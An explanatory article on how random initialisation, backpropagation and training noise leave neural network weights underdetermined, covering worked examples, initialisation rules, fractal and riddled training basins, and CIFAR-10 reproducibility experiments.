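# Random initialisation, backpropagation and the arbitrariness of learned weights: how far they make neural networks brittle

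## How a network gets its weights, and why the data do not settle them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that together determine its output for any input. The smallest networks have fewer than ten weights, and large language models have billions. A program gives the weights starting values, usually random (the initialisation), and then adjusts them little by little, over many passes through a set of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the answers in the examples. One complete training from one random start is called a run.

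Training a network again from different random values produces different weights. If both networks score equally well on test examples, engineers often treat them as interchangeable, though it is not obvious that they are. A network is brittle if it fails, or changes its behaviour a great deal, after a change that should not matter. That change may be in the input, such as a little noise in a photograph that alters the label, or in the seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices. Starting from random weights could make networks brittle in both ways, but how far it does so depends a good deal on which features of the trained network are left to chance.

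### One step of training

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Most units also add a constant, the bias, to the sum, and it counts as a weight here. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units because the training examples specify the right output but not what these units should compute.

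Training needs a measure of error, the loss. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made the method famous, used half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. Gradient descent works out, for each weight w, how fast the loss E would rise if that weight grew, and moves the weight a little the other way:

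new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The derivative ∂E/∂w is hard to compute for a weight near the input, because that weight affects the loss only through all the layers above it. Backpropagation computes every derivative in two passes through the network. The forward pass computes and stores the output of each unit. The backward pass starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to turn it, layer by layer, into an error signal for each unit. The derivative for a connection's weight is the error signal of the unit the connection feeds multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from.

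Backpropagation can be worked through by hand in a network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit, one output and no biases. Suppose the weight into the hidden unit is u = 0.5, the weight out of it is v = 0.4, and the input and target are both 1. In the forward pass, the hidden unit outputs 0.5 and the network outputs 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the loss is ½(0.2 − 1)² = 0.32. In the backward pass, the error at the output is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the derivative of the loss with respect to v is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The error signal at the hidden unit is −0.8 × 0.4 = −0.32, which is also the derivative with respect to u because the input is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, v becomes 0.44 and u becomes 0.532. The output rises to 0.234 and the loss falls to 0.293.

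The derivative for v contains the current value of u, and vice versa, so the same example would have moved the weights in a different direction if they had started at different values.

The first worry about this procedure was that it would get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this happened very rarely, and only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections created paths around these minima. But each extra connection also adds an unknown weight for the same examples to determine.

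### Why the start is random, and how large it should be

If two hidden units in the same layer start with the same incoming and outgoing weights, they give the same output for every input. They also get the same error signal, because the backward pass multiplies the same errors by the same outgoing weights. Gradient descent therefore changes them by the same amount, and they stay identical throughout training. A layer of 500 such units can do no more than one unit can. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called this the problem of symmetry breaking in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, their longer account of the method. They pointed out that if all weights start equal and the task requires unequal ones, the system can never learn the task. Starting every weight at zero is no better. In the small ReLU network above, both derivatives would be zero, so neither weight would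 ever change.

They solved this by starting from small random weights. One of their networks learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs reads the same in both directions, and its initial weights were drawn uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.3. Any scheme that made the units different would have worked, and choosing weights at random is just an easy way to do it.

How small the weights should be became a pressing matter once networks grew deep, and the answer follows from a short calculation. Take a unit that receives n inputs and computes the sum s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Draw the weights independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), and assume that the inputs share one distribution and are independent of the weights. The variances of the n products then add up:

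Var(s) = n σ² E[x²]

where E[x²] is the average squared input. Each x is itself the output of a ReLU in the layer below, so x = max(0, s′) for some earlier sum s′. That sum is symmetric around zero, and the ReLU removes its negative half, which leaves E[x²] = ½ Var(s′). Put together:

Var(s) = ½ n σ² Var(s′)

Every layer multiplies the variance of the signal by ½nσ², and L layers of equal width multiply it by (½nσ²) to the power L. Unless the factor is close to 1, the signal explodes or dies out in a deep network. Setting it to exactly 1 gives

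σ² = 2/n

For a unit with 512 inputs, the variance is 2/512, so the standard deviation is 0.0625. If the standard deviation were 0.1 instead, the signal would grow 1.6-fold at each layer, or more than a million-fold over thirty layers. If it were 0.01, the signal would shrink to 0.16 of its size at each layer.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proposed this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. The same reasoning applied to the backward pass gives a variance of 2 divided by the number of outgoing connections, and they showed that satisfying either condition is enough in ordinary designs. They built on an earlier rule from Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, who treated the units as roughly linear near the start of training, so the factor of ½ does not arise. The forward pass then requires a variance of 1/n_in and the backward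 pass 1/n_out, and Glorot and Bengio compromised on 2/(n_in + n_out). Researchers had usually drawn weights uniformly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), so the gradient lost about two thirds of its variance at each layer as it passed backward through the network. Both derivations rest on convenient assumptions, and Nguyen (2021), in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*, called them heuristic and supplied a proof for ReLU networks.

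The factor of ½ can determine whether a very deep network trains at all. He and colleagues trained a 22-layer ReLU network successfully with both rules, although the error began to fall earlier with theirs. At 30 layers, the network with the older rule stalled completely because its gradients had almost vanished. Where both rules worked, they found neither clearly more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a 14-layer network had an error of 33.90% with the older rule and 33.82% with the newer one.

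The initialisation rules get training under way, as their designers intended. The formula 2/n depends on the width of a layer, not on the task. It sets the spread of the starting weights and leaves their individual values to chance. Nobody derived it by asking which starting weights lead to functions that work well on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, count initialisation schemes among the choices that engineers make for convenience but that can determine how a system behaves in use.

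### Two weights, one equation

The smallest model in which the data can fail to settle the weights has two weights and no hidden units. It takes two inputs and predicts w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. Suppose the two inputs have the same value, a, in every training example, and the target is 2a. The prediction is then (w₁ + w₂)a, so any of the infinitely many pairs of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits every example exactly.

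For a single example the loss is ½a²(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are both a²(w₁ + w₂ − 2), so each update adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. If a = 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weights start at (0.6, −0.2), their sum is 0.4 and the derivative is −1.6. The first update adds 0.16 to each weight, which brings them to (0.76, −0.04), and their difference is still 0.8. The steps get smaller as the sum approaches 2, and training ends at (1.4, 0.6).

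| Start | End of training | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, −0.2) | (1.4, 0.6) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| (−0.5, 0.7) | (0.4, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.4 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither would an ordinary held-out test, because its inputs also come from the training distribution and so have the form (a, a). The models give different answers only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the random starting weights determine each answer.

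*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that in linear models with any number of weights, gradient descent can move the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, and that with a loss of this type it ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. *Direction Matters* (2020) describes the same behaviour in stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, which estimates the derivatives from one or a few examples at a time. Training does not change any part of the starting weights that is at right angles to the training inputs. Gruber and Avron (2024) point out in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* that gradient descent can therefore reach any perfect fit from a suitable start. In the example, starting at (1, −1) gives the weights (2, 0), but one has to know beforehand that (2, 0) is the answer one wants.

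Weight decay easily removes the dependence on the starting weights. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which amounts to adding a penalty of ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, with λ a small positive number. Each step now multiplies the gap between the weights by 1 − ηλ, so the gap shrinks towards zero. With a = 1, both weights approach 2/(2 + λ) from any start, which is about 0.995 for λ = 0.01.

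Now suppose that the target depends only on the first input, so that the true weights are (2, 0) and the correct answer at (1, 0) is 2. Every run with weight decay predicts about 0.995, roughly half the correct value. One run without weight decay came closer, with 1.4, by luck. A procedure can therefore give consistent results across seeds and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Agreement between runs is evidence that the procedure favours one solution, but that solution may be wrong. The procedure's inductive bias is whatever in the architecture, initialisation or training method makes it favour some solutions over others. Here it is a preference for small, equal weights, which nothing in the data justifies.

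D'Amour and colleagues named the general condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A procedure that selects predictors only by held-out performance will return an arbitrary one of these predictors, even if another has the structure that the application needs. They also found underspecification in working systems, including image classifiers and medical models, using stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal behaviour that the held-out test does not check.

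They distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of why trained models fail in use, which is a structural mismatch between the training data and the application. Their example of a mismatch is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors thought were cancerous. The ink may reflect information that is missing from the picture of the lesion, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use it, and we would expect every run to have the same defect. In an underspecified problem, a good predictor and a bad one fit the data equally well, and runs differ in how they fail. The two-weight model with weight decay fits neither description neatly. The weights (2, 0) fit the data perfectly, so there is no structural conflict, yet every run makes the same mistake. Variation between runs is therefore a good sign that the data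 did not fully determine the result, but runs can also agree for other reasons.

### Freedom that changes nothing

Much of the freedom in a network's weights is harmless. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and a layer of H units can be ordered in H! ways. If the units use tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the network's function unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Reed and Marks (1999) combine these symmetries in their textbook *Neural Smithing* and calculate that a layer of H tanh units has at least 2^H × H! equivalent settings of its weights. For ten units, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800 = 3,715,891,200 settings that compute the same function. ReLU units do not allow sign flips, but one can double the weight into such a unit and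 halve the weight out of it without changing the function. In the hand-worked example, u = 1 and v = 0.2 define the same function as u = 0.5 and v = 0.4.

Two runs may therefore produce networks whose weights look nothing alike but which give the same output for every possible input. Counting solutions, or measuring how far apart they are, does not show whether chance has affected anything important.

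Reed and Marks also report a theorem by Sussmann that limits this reassurance. In a tanh network with one hidden layer and no superfluous units, reordering and sign flips are the only changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Two such networks that cannot be matched by these changes must therefore give different outputs for some input. The theorem does not establish where they differ or by how much. The difference may be negligible everywhere, or it may be small on inputs resembling the training data and large elsewhere, as with the three models at (1, 0). One has to compare the outputs to find out.

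### Where chance enters

Initialisation is not the only source of randomness in a training run. Programs usually also shuffle the training examples at random and compute each update from a small batch. A seed may fix the initialisation, the data order or both, and readers need to know which to interpret an experiment that varies "the seed". Some randomness remains even when the seed fixes both. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel and do not always finish in the same order, so two runs with identical seeds can gradually diverge.

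In the two-weight model without weight decay, only the initialisation matters. Every example moves the weights along the same line, so if training converges, the order of the examples doesn't affect the final weights. In a network with hidden units, the order can affect them, because each derivative depends on the current values of other weights, and an early difference alters every later step. Even a network with nine weights can reach different end points from starting weights that differ very slightly.

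How much the starting weights affect a realistic network after training depends on the rest of the training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and varied the scale of the random starting weights, with ten seeds at each scale. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but their average accuracy on test images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread across scales essentially unchanged. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, cut it to 4.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum,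 weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, removed it and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

Das and colleagues conclude that, under modern training recipes, a good initialisation mainly makes training possible and should not be expected to have a lasting effect on the result. Their evidence is strong for the scale of the weights and for average accuracy on these ten categories. It does not cover the individual values that the seed picks, because they varied the scale and averaged over seeds. Two networks that each misclassify 5.8% of the test photographs may fail on exactly the same ones, or give different answers on as many as 11.6% of them.

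## A network learning exclusive-or: tiny changes in the start, different end points

Exclusive-or is a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute it, but two hidden units are enough. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights, counting six connections and three biases. In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) used this network to examine Rumelhart and colleagues' claim that gradient descent rarely gets stuck.

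They trained the network with 114 combinations of two learning rates, three settings of momentum (which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one) and 19 ranges for the random starting weights, from ±0.1 to ±10. A run succeeded if all four outputs were on the right side of 0.5 within 50,000 passes through the four examples. Few runs failed when the starting weights lay within ±0.5, the usual choice at the time. For ranges between ±2 and ±4, the failure rate varied from 5% to 50%. Some of these percentages are much more reliable than others, because the number of runs per combination ranged from 8 to 8,355, depending on the computers available.

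Large starting weights can slow learning. The units used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost flat for large sums, so its derivatives there are close to zero. Kolen and Pollack thought this might explain failures at ranges above ±10, but not the wide variation between ±2 and ±4. They concluded that Rumelhart and colleagues had seen so few failures because their networks always started from small weights.

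### Maps of the starting weights

To see which starts failed, Kolen and Pollack fixed seven of the nine starting weights and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Each two-dimensional slice took 40,000 deterministic runs of up to 200 passes. They shaded every starting point by how quickly the run succeeded, with black for failure. Fast, slow and failed runs formed intricate patterns, rather than the smooth patches that would appear if similar starts led to similar runs. Kolen and Pollack magnified one complicated region until neighbouring starts were 0.004 apart.

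Kolen and Pollack then trained the network on "or", an easier function that equals 1 when at least one input is 1. A map of how long the network took to learn it looked smooth, but a map of where training ended did not. They had no exact way to tell which end points were equivalent, so they grouped the networks by the signs of their nine weights, which allows 2⁹ = 512 classes. The runs ended in 37 of these classes, and some runs had not yet learned the function after 200 passes. The borders between classes resembled fractals, shapes that reveal new detail at every magnification, and still showed detail when neighbouring starting points differed by 0.000016.

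The sign classes exaggerate the differences between networks. Swapping the two hidden units of a finished network can move it to another class without changing its function. A weight that ends at 0.01 instead of −0.01 can also change the class, with almost no effect on the output. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, all of which were in the training set, so every network that learned the task gives the same rounded answer to every possible input. On these maps, the start affects the final weights and whether training succeeds in time, but there are no unfamiliar inputs on which successful networks could differ.

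Kolen and Pollack wrote that for engineers the sensitivity means "nothing at all", because anyone who finds a good set of weights can copy it. But engineers must first recognise that the weights are good, which is easy with four possible inputs and much harder when the network will be given photographs it hasn't been tested on. They were more worried about science, because researchers at the time were comparing the behaviour of trained networks with psychological data, and a colleague who repeated such an experiment from other starting weights might get a different result. Kolen and Pollack wanted researchers to publish the exact starting weights used in these studies or file them in a public database.

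### How large steps separate neighbouring starts

Kolen and Pollack put the fractal-like borders down to a combination of three things: the problem has several solutions, the steps have a finite size, and the updates are nonlinear. A network with two weights is enough to show how these work together. Take the earlier hand-worked network with weights u and v, but let its hidden unit pass its sum on unchanged. The input and the target are again both 1, so the output is uv and the loss is ½(uv − 1)². The updates are

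new u = u − ηv(uv − 1)

new v = v − ηu(uv − 1)

Weights that start equal stay equal, and in that case both updates reduce to

new u = u × (1 + η − ηu²)

Two end points with equal weights fit the example exactly, one with both weights at 1 and one with both at −1. When the steps are very small, any positive start converges to 1 and any negative start to −1. But with a learning rate of 0.5, a start above √3, about 1.73, makes the bracket negative, so the first step turns the weights negative.

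| Start (u = v) | After one step | After two steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1.8 | −0.22 | −0.32 | −1 |
| 2.2 | −2.02 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 2.23 | −2.20 | 2.02 | −1 |
| 2.3 | −2.63 | 5.18 | diverges |

Between √3 and √5 (about 2.24), the two outcomes alternate in infinitely many bands, which get narrower towards √5. Beyond √5, the weights grow without limit. With a learning rate of 0.01, all five starts in the table end at 1. Both solutions have uv = 1, so here too the choice between them does not affect the output.

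A network with more hidden units has many more solutions. Kolen and Pollack compared training such a network to the movement of a particle among many bodies that all attract it. The particle might not take a simple path to any one of them. They thought this explained why other researchers had found that adding hidden units slowed learning.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) supports the emphasis on step size. It derives the exact step size above which training no longer converges in problems like the one above, where a product of two numbers has to match a target. Near that step size, infinitesimal changes in the start can lead to substantially different outcomes, while smaller steps give stable outcomes. The paper also reports chaos in deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

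The border between training settings that succeed and those that fail can be complicated too. Kolen and Pollack found that, for a slightly larger network, tiny changes in learning rate or momentum could decide whether a run succeeded in time. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found that the border between settings that keep training stable and settings that make it diverge is a fractal.

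### Riddled basins

The set of starting weights from which training ends at the same solution, or the same family of solutions, is that solution's basin of attraction. In the table above, the basins consist of bands with some width, so anyone who knows the start precisely enough can predict the end, unless the start lies exactly on a border. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that this may not hold for real networks. They propose that the basins of real networks are riddled, which means that within any distance of any start in the basin, however short, a positive share of the other starts lead somewhere else. An ordinary fractal border has no volume, so a randomly chosen start almost never lies on it, whereas every start in a riddled basin is in effect on the border.

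Their argument begins with a four-weight network that has one input, two tanh hidden units, one output and no biases. It learns eight random pairs of numbers, using all eight at every step. Hidden units that start identical stay identical, so the settings with identical units form a plane that training cannot leave. The settings in which one unit is the exact opposite of the other form another such plane. From most random starts, the weights approach one of the two planes, although they may also diverge at high learning rates.

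At a learning rate of 2.7, weights in the plane of identical units keep moving chaotically, and a small gap between two trajectories grows by about 13% per step on average. The plane weakly attracts trajectories from outside, so their distance from it shrinks by about 2% per step on average. But Ly and Gong found that this distance grew over 28.9% of stretches of 32 steps, and still grew over 0.7% of stretches of 512 steps.

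These stretches of growth make the holes in the basin. A few points in the plane push nearby trajectories away, and a trajectory that comes close to one of them may escape to the other plane or diverge. The chaotic motion passes near every part of the region it covers, including these points, so starts that escape lie next to starts that do not, at every scale. A basin with these properties is riddled, according to established theory. For this small model, Ly and Gong derived the planes mathematically, but they obtained the growth rates by simulation and inferred the repelling points from fluctuations in those rates. A map of more than four million starts showed the two main outcomes interwoven in a pattern like a butterfly, with further detail at each magnification.

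The strength of the effect depends on how fast predictions improve as the start becomes more precise. Take many pairs of starts in which no weight differs by more than ε, train both members of each pair in exactly the same way, and let f(ε) be the share of pairs that end in different places. For small ε, this share follows

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. To halve f, one has to divide ε by 2^(1/φ). If the border between two basins is a smooth curve, φ is 1, and halving the gap between the starts halves the share of surprises. Ly and Gong measured φ = 0.08003 in the four-weight model. Halving the share then requires starts about 5,800 times closer together, nearly four orders of magnitude. A newspaper column on the study, السيد's *فراشة الآلة.. حين لا تكفي معرفة البداية لمعرفة النهاية*, puts this at 24 orders of magnitude, but that would need an exponent of about 0.013 and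 does not match the revised text of the paper. Even with the larger exponent, a 10¹⁶-fold gain in precision, roughly all that standard double-precision numbers offer, would cut the share of surprises only about 19-fold.

### From four weights to 12,036

Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks. Their main example is VGG-12, a twelve-layer image classifier that they cut down to 12,036 weights so they could train it many thousands of times. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, with half of the training images deliberately mislabelled. They kept the order of the data the same in every run. They also repeated the key measurements on ordinary processors, which do the arithmetic in the same order every time, so that only the starting weights differed.

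During training, all the weights of some units in the last hidden layer shrank almost to zero. Ly and Gong recorded which units had vanished in this way after 30 passes and counted each combination as a separate end point. The 255 × 255 starts on one map led to 1,772 end points. Around one point on the map, they varied the difference between starts over ten orders of magnitude and found φ = 0.000 ± 0.002, meaning that smaller differences did not make the end point measurably more predictable. When they changed only the last binary digit of a single weight, the smallest change the computer can store, 47.7% of pairs still reached different end points.

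Much of this variety may have no effect on the network's answers, because two end points may differ only in the order of the units. The number 1,772 is therefore a poor guide to how many different functions training produced. The networks on the map also had similar test accuracies, averaging 97.6%, except for those whose weights all shrank towards zero, which did no better than guessing.

Ly and Gong therefore compared the networks' answers as well. Two networks trained from almost identical starts disagreed on about 2.9% of the images, however close the starts were. Each network misclassified 2.4% of the test images, so two networks could disagree on at most 4.8%. The 2.9% probably also refers to test images, in which case the networks share some of their errors but far from all. Mislabelled data did not cause the disagreement, because it was 3.5% with correct labels. In that case it fell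 to zero for the smallest differences between starts, which Ly and Gong attribute to rounding.

Their most striking figure comes from BERT, a language model that they trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Pairs of networks with nearly identical starts disagreed on 27% of the reviews on average. Because there are only two possible answers, one network must be wrong whenever two disagree, so the networks must have misclassified at least 13.5% of the reviews on average. That error rate is high for this kind of task and suggests that some of the training runs went badly. If so, the 27% does not show that equally good networks can differ this much.

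Ordinary chaos during a long but temporary phase of training could also explain the flat line in the VGG-12 measurements. Thirty passes through MNIST in batches of 128 images take about 14,000 steps. If a gap between two runs grew by 0.2% per step, it would grow more than a trillion-fold by the end. Starts that differ by one part in ten billion could then end up as far apart as starts that differ visibly, and f(ε) would look constant over the whole range that Ly and Gong tested, even if the basins were ordinary ones with a fine but finite structure. Ly and Gong's wording is consistent with this explanation, since they describe the deep networks as showing "riddling-like" behaviour and call riddled basins a "candidate" principle.

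The distinction matters less in practice than in theory, because no one can set a weight more precisely than a computer can store it. It matters for the stronger claim that the outcome of training could be undecidable, meaning that no procedure could predict it in every case. Ly and Gong mention undecidability only for idealised systems, whose starting points are real numbers with infinitely many digits. A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of digits and trains for a fixed number of steps, so completing a deterministic run always shows where it ends.

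*L'Intelligenza artificiale è imprevedibile per una ragione matematica* (Pace, 2026) reports that the study has appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Ly and Gong have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Other researchers had already found that one-bit changes can alter ordinary image classifiers, so more than one study supports the finding of sensitivity. The explanation by riddled basins is newer and has much less evidence behind it.

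### Small steps and their price

In the four-weight model, the riddling disappears at a learning rate of 0.1. Lower learning rates also made the deep networks reproducible. With correctly labelled digits, reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the disagreement from 3.5% to about 0.4%. For BERT, a rate 500 times smaller than the near-optimal one cut the disagreement from 27% to 0.1%.

In most of Ly and Gong's set-ups, however, the networks trained less well at the rates that made them reproducible. Ly and Gong suggest that reproducibility generally trades off against performance. A Spanish group reported a similar result in May 2026. According to Renascença's *Investigadores revelam que o caos controlado acelera a aprendizagem da IA* (2026), the group found that networks learn fastest near the learning rate at which training becomes chaotic. Training was orderly but slower at lower rates,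 and learning collapsed at very high rates.

A network that learns slowly can still reach the same quality, though, if it is trained for longer. Some of the agreement at low learning rates may also be trivial, because two networks that start almost identical and barely change will give almost identical answers. Ly and Gong themselves did not find the trade-off in VGG-12 when the labels were correct.

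If symmetry is part of the cause, removing it may make results reproducible without small steps. Ly and Gong propose changing the network so that its units are no longer interchangeable, and they cite earlier work in which removing symmetries made the outcome depend less on the start. In 1990, Kolen and Pollack similarly recommended looking for an algorithm that first factors the symmetry out of the network. Nobody has yet mapped the basins of networks altered in this way.

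## Image classifiers trained again and again on CIFAR-10: when runs part and whether it matters

A network that has learned exclusive-or has already seen every possible input, but an image classifier in use is almost always labelling photographs that were not in its training data. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a cat, a ship or a lorry. Networks train on 50,000 of them and are tested on the other 10,000. Small networks learn the task quickly enough for researchers to repeat the same training thousands of times.

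Most of the networks in these experiments are residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The number in a name such as ResNet-14 is the number of layers.

### One source of chance at a time

Besides the starting weights, data order and rounding, training an image classifier usually involves another source of chance, the random crops and flips of the training images. To measure their separate effects, Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-14 100 times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The networks classified about 90% of the test images correctly. A program can remove the variation in rounding, but it then runs about 15% slower.

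| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| Last binary digit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

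Varying all the sources together produced almost exactly as much disagreement as varying one. It would have produced much more if the sources contributed separately. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed its last binary digit, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and this produced nearly the full variation. This suggests that any source of chance that alters the weights at all sets off the same divergence, so a second source adds little.

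The runs diverge quickly. In one pair that differed by a single digit, test accuracy was 25.7% and 25.6% after one pass through the training images, 33.5% and 31.1% after two, and 41.3% and 30.9% after three. After all 500 passes, the accuracies were close again, at 90.0% and 90.1%.

Networks without hidden layers do not show this instability. When Summers and Dinneen changed one digit in a linear classifier, none of its test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the instability return.

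The effect also appeared in other image classifiers, on ImageNet, and in a small language model trained on newspaper text. It was weaker on MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, where a one-digit change made two runs disagree on 0.30% of test images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer ResNet and found that the result depends on the length of training. He multiplied one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 passes, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, and networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short runs, the figures were 7.0% to 7.5% for the small change and about 8.5% for different seeds, so the effect of the small change takes time to grow. Differences in training length and settings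 may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the starting weights or the data order matter more.

Fixing the seed for the starting weights therefore does very little to make a network reproducible unless everything else is fixed too, down to the order of the floating-point additions.

### When a small push stops mattering

These experiments do not show whether two runs reached neighbouring versions of one solution or separate solutions. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different random data orders and image alterations. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights.

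Call the final weights A and B. A blend takes a share α of each weight from A and the rest from B. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss L of a blend exceeds the corresponding blend of the two losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B) ]

In a bowl-shaped region, the loss on the line never exceeds this blend, so the barrier is zero. A positive barrier means the two networks do not lie in the same bowl. Researchers call networks without a barrier linearly mode connected. Frankle and colleagues found that copies made at the very beginning of training ended with a barrier between them, but copies made after an early period of instability did not.

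Ordinary training noise keeps pushing the copies apart until training ends, so their experiment could not separate the effect of one early disturbance from that of thousands of later ones. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the noise. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same images in the same order with deterministic arithmetic, and confirmed that the copies stayed identical. Then they perturbed one copy's weights once, at a chosen point in training, and trained both copies to the end. Some perturbations followed the gradient from an extra batch of images, and others went in a random direction. Training took 25,000 steps, or 64 passes through the data, and the networks reached about 89% test accuracy.

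At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights led to a large barrier. So did changing a single weight by an amount well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same changes had much less effect after only 125 steps (0.5% of training), while the learning rate was still rising towards its full value. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the size of the starting weights left any barrier.

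Summers and Dinneen's results seem to contradict this, but they measured the spread of accuracy rather than the barrier, and their runs received repeated random disturbances rather than a single push. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and introduced randomness for the remaining 450. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as when training was random from the start. Two networks can lie in the same bowl and still label individual photographs differently, and Kwok and colleagues found that even pairs with no barrier differed internally. The choice of bowl thus seems to be settled very early, long before the answers to particular images.

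The growth of the gap is harder to explain. In the simplest kind of chaos, the distance between two runs grows by a fixed percentage at each step, so a smaller push takes longer to have the same effect. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance between the weights or the barrier, and the curves for pushes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. These findings count somewhat against steady chaotic growth as an explanation of Ly and Gong's results on digits, although a burst of growth in the first few steps might produce similar curves. The findings also don't establish that the basins are riddled.

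Kwok and colleagues also looked for training settings that would remove the early sensitivity. Training was more stable with a wider, shallower network or with a learning rate that rose ten times more slowly, but even combining the two did not eliminate the barriers. Their evidence on batch size and weight decay is confusing, because the main text describes larger batches as stabilising and weight decay as destabilising, while an appendix describes the reverse.

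Starting from a network that has already learned a related task helps much more. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger ResNet on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, and then on CIFAR-10. Pushes of up to 1% at the start of this second stage left no measurable barrier. But the final weights were far apart, at a distance of 39.4 after a push of 0.001% and 40.4 after a push of 1%, so anyone judging by distance alone would have wrongly concluded that they were two separate solutions. With language models, longer initial training sometimes made further training less stable. Kwok's team suspects that the models had adapted too closely to their original data, but did not test this.

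### Separate solutions or reordered copies

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them. For example, network A has one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no biases. Its weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1, so it outputs the absolute value of x. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with incoming weights −1 and 1, so it computes the same function. Halfway between A and B, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every x. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, the loss is 0 at A and B but ½ at the midpoint. Swapping the two units in B removes the barrier, because it makes B identical to A.

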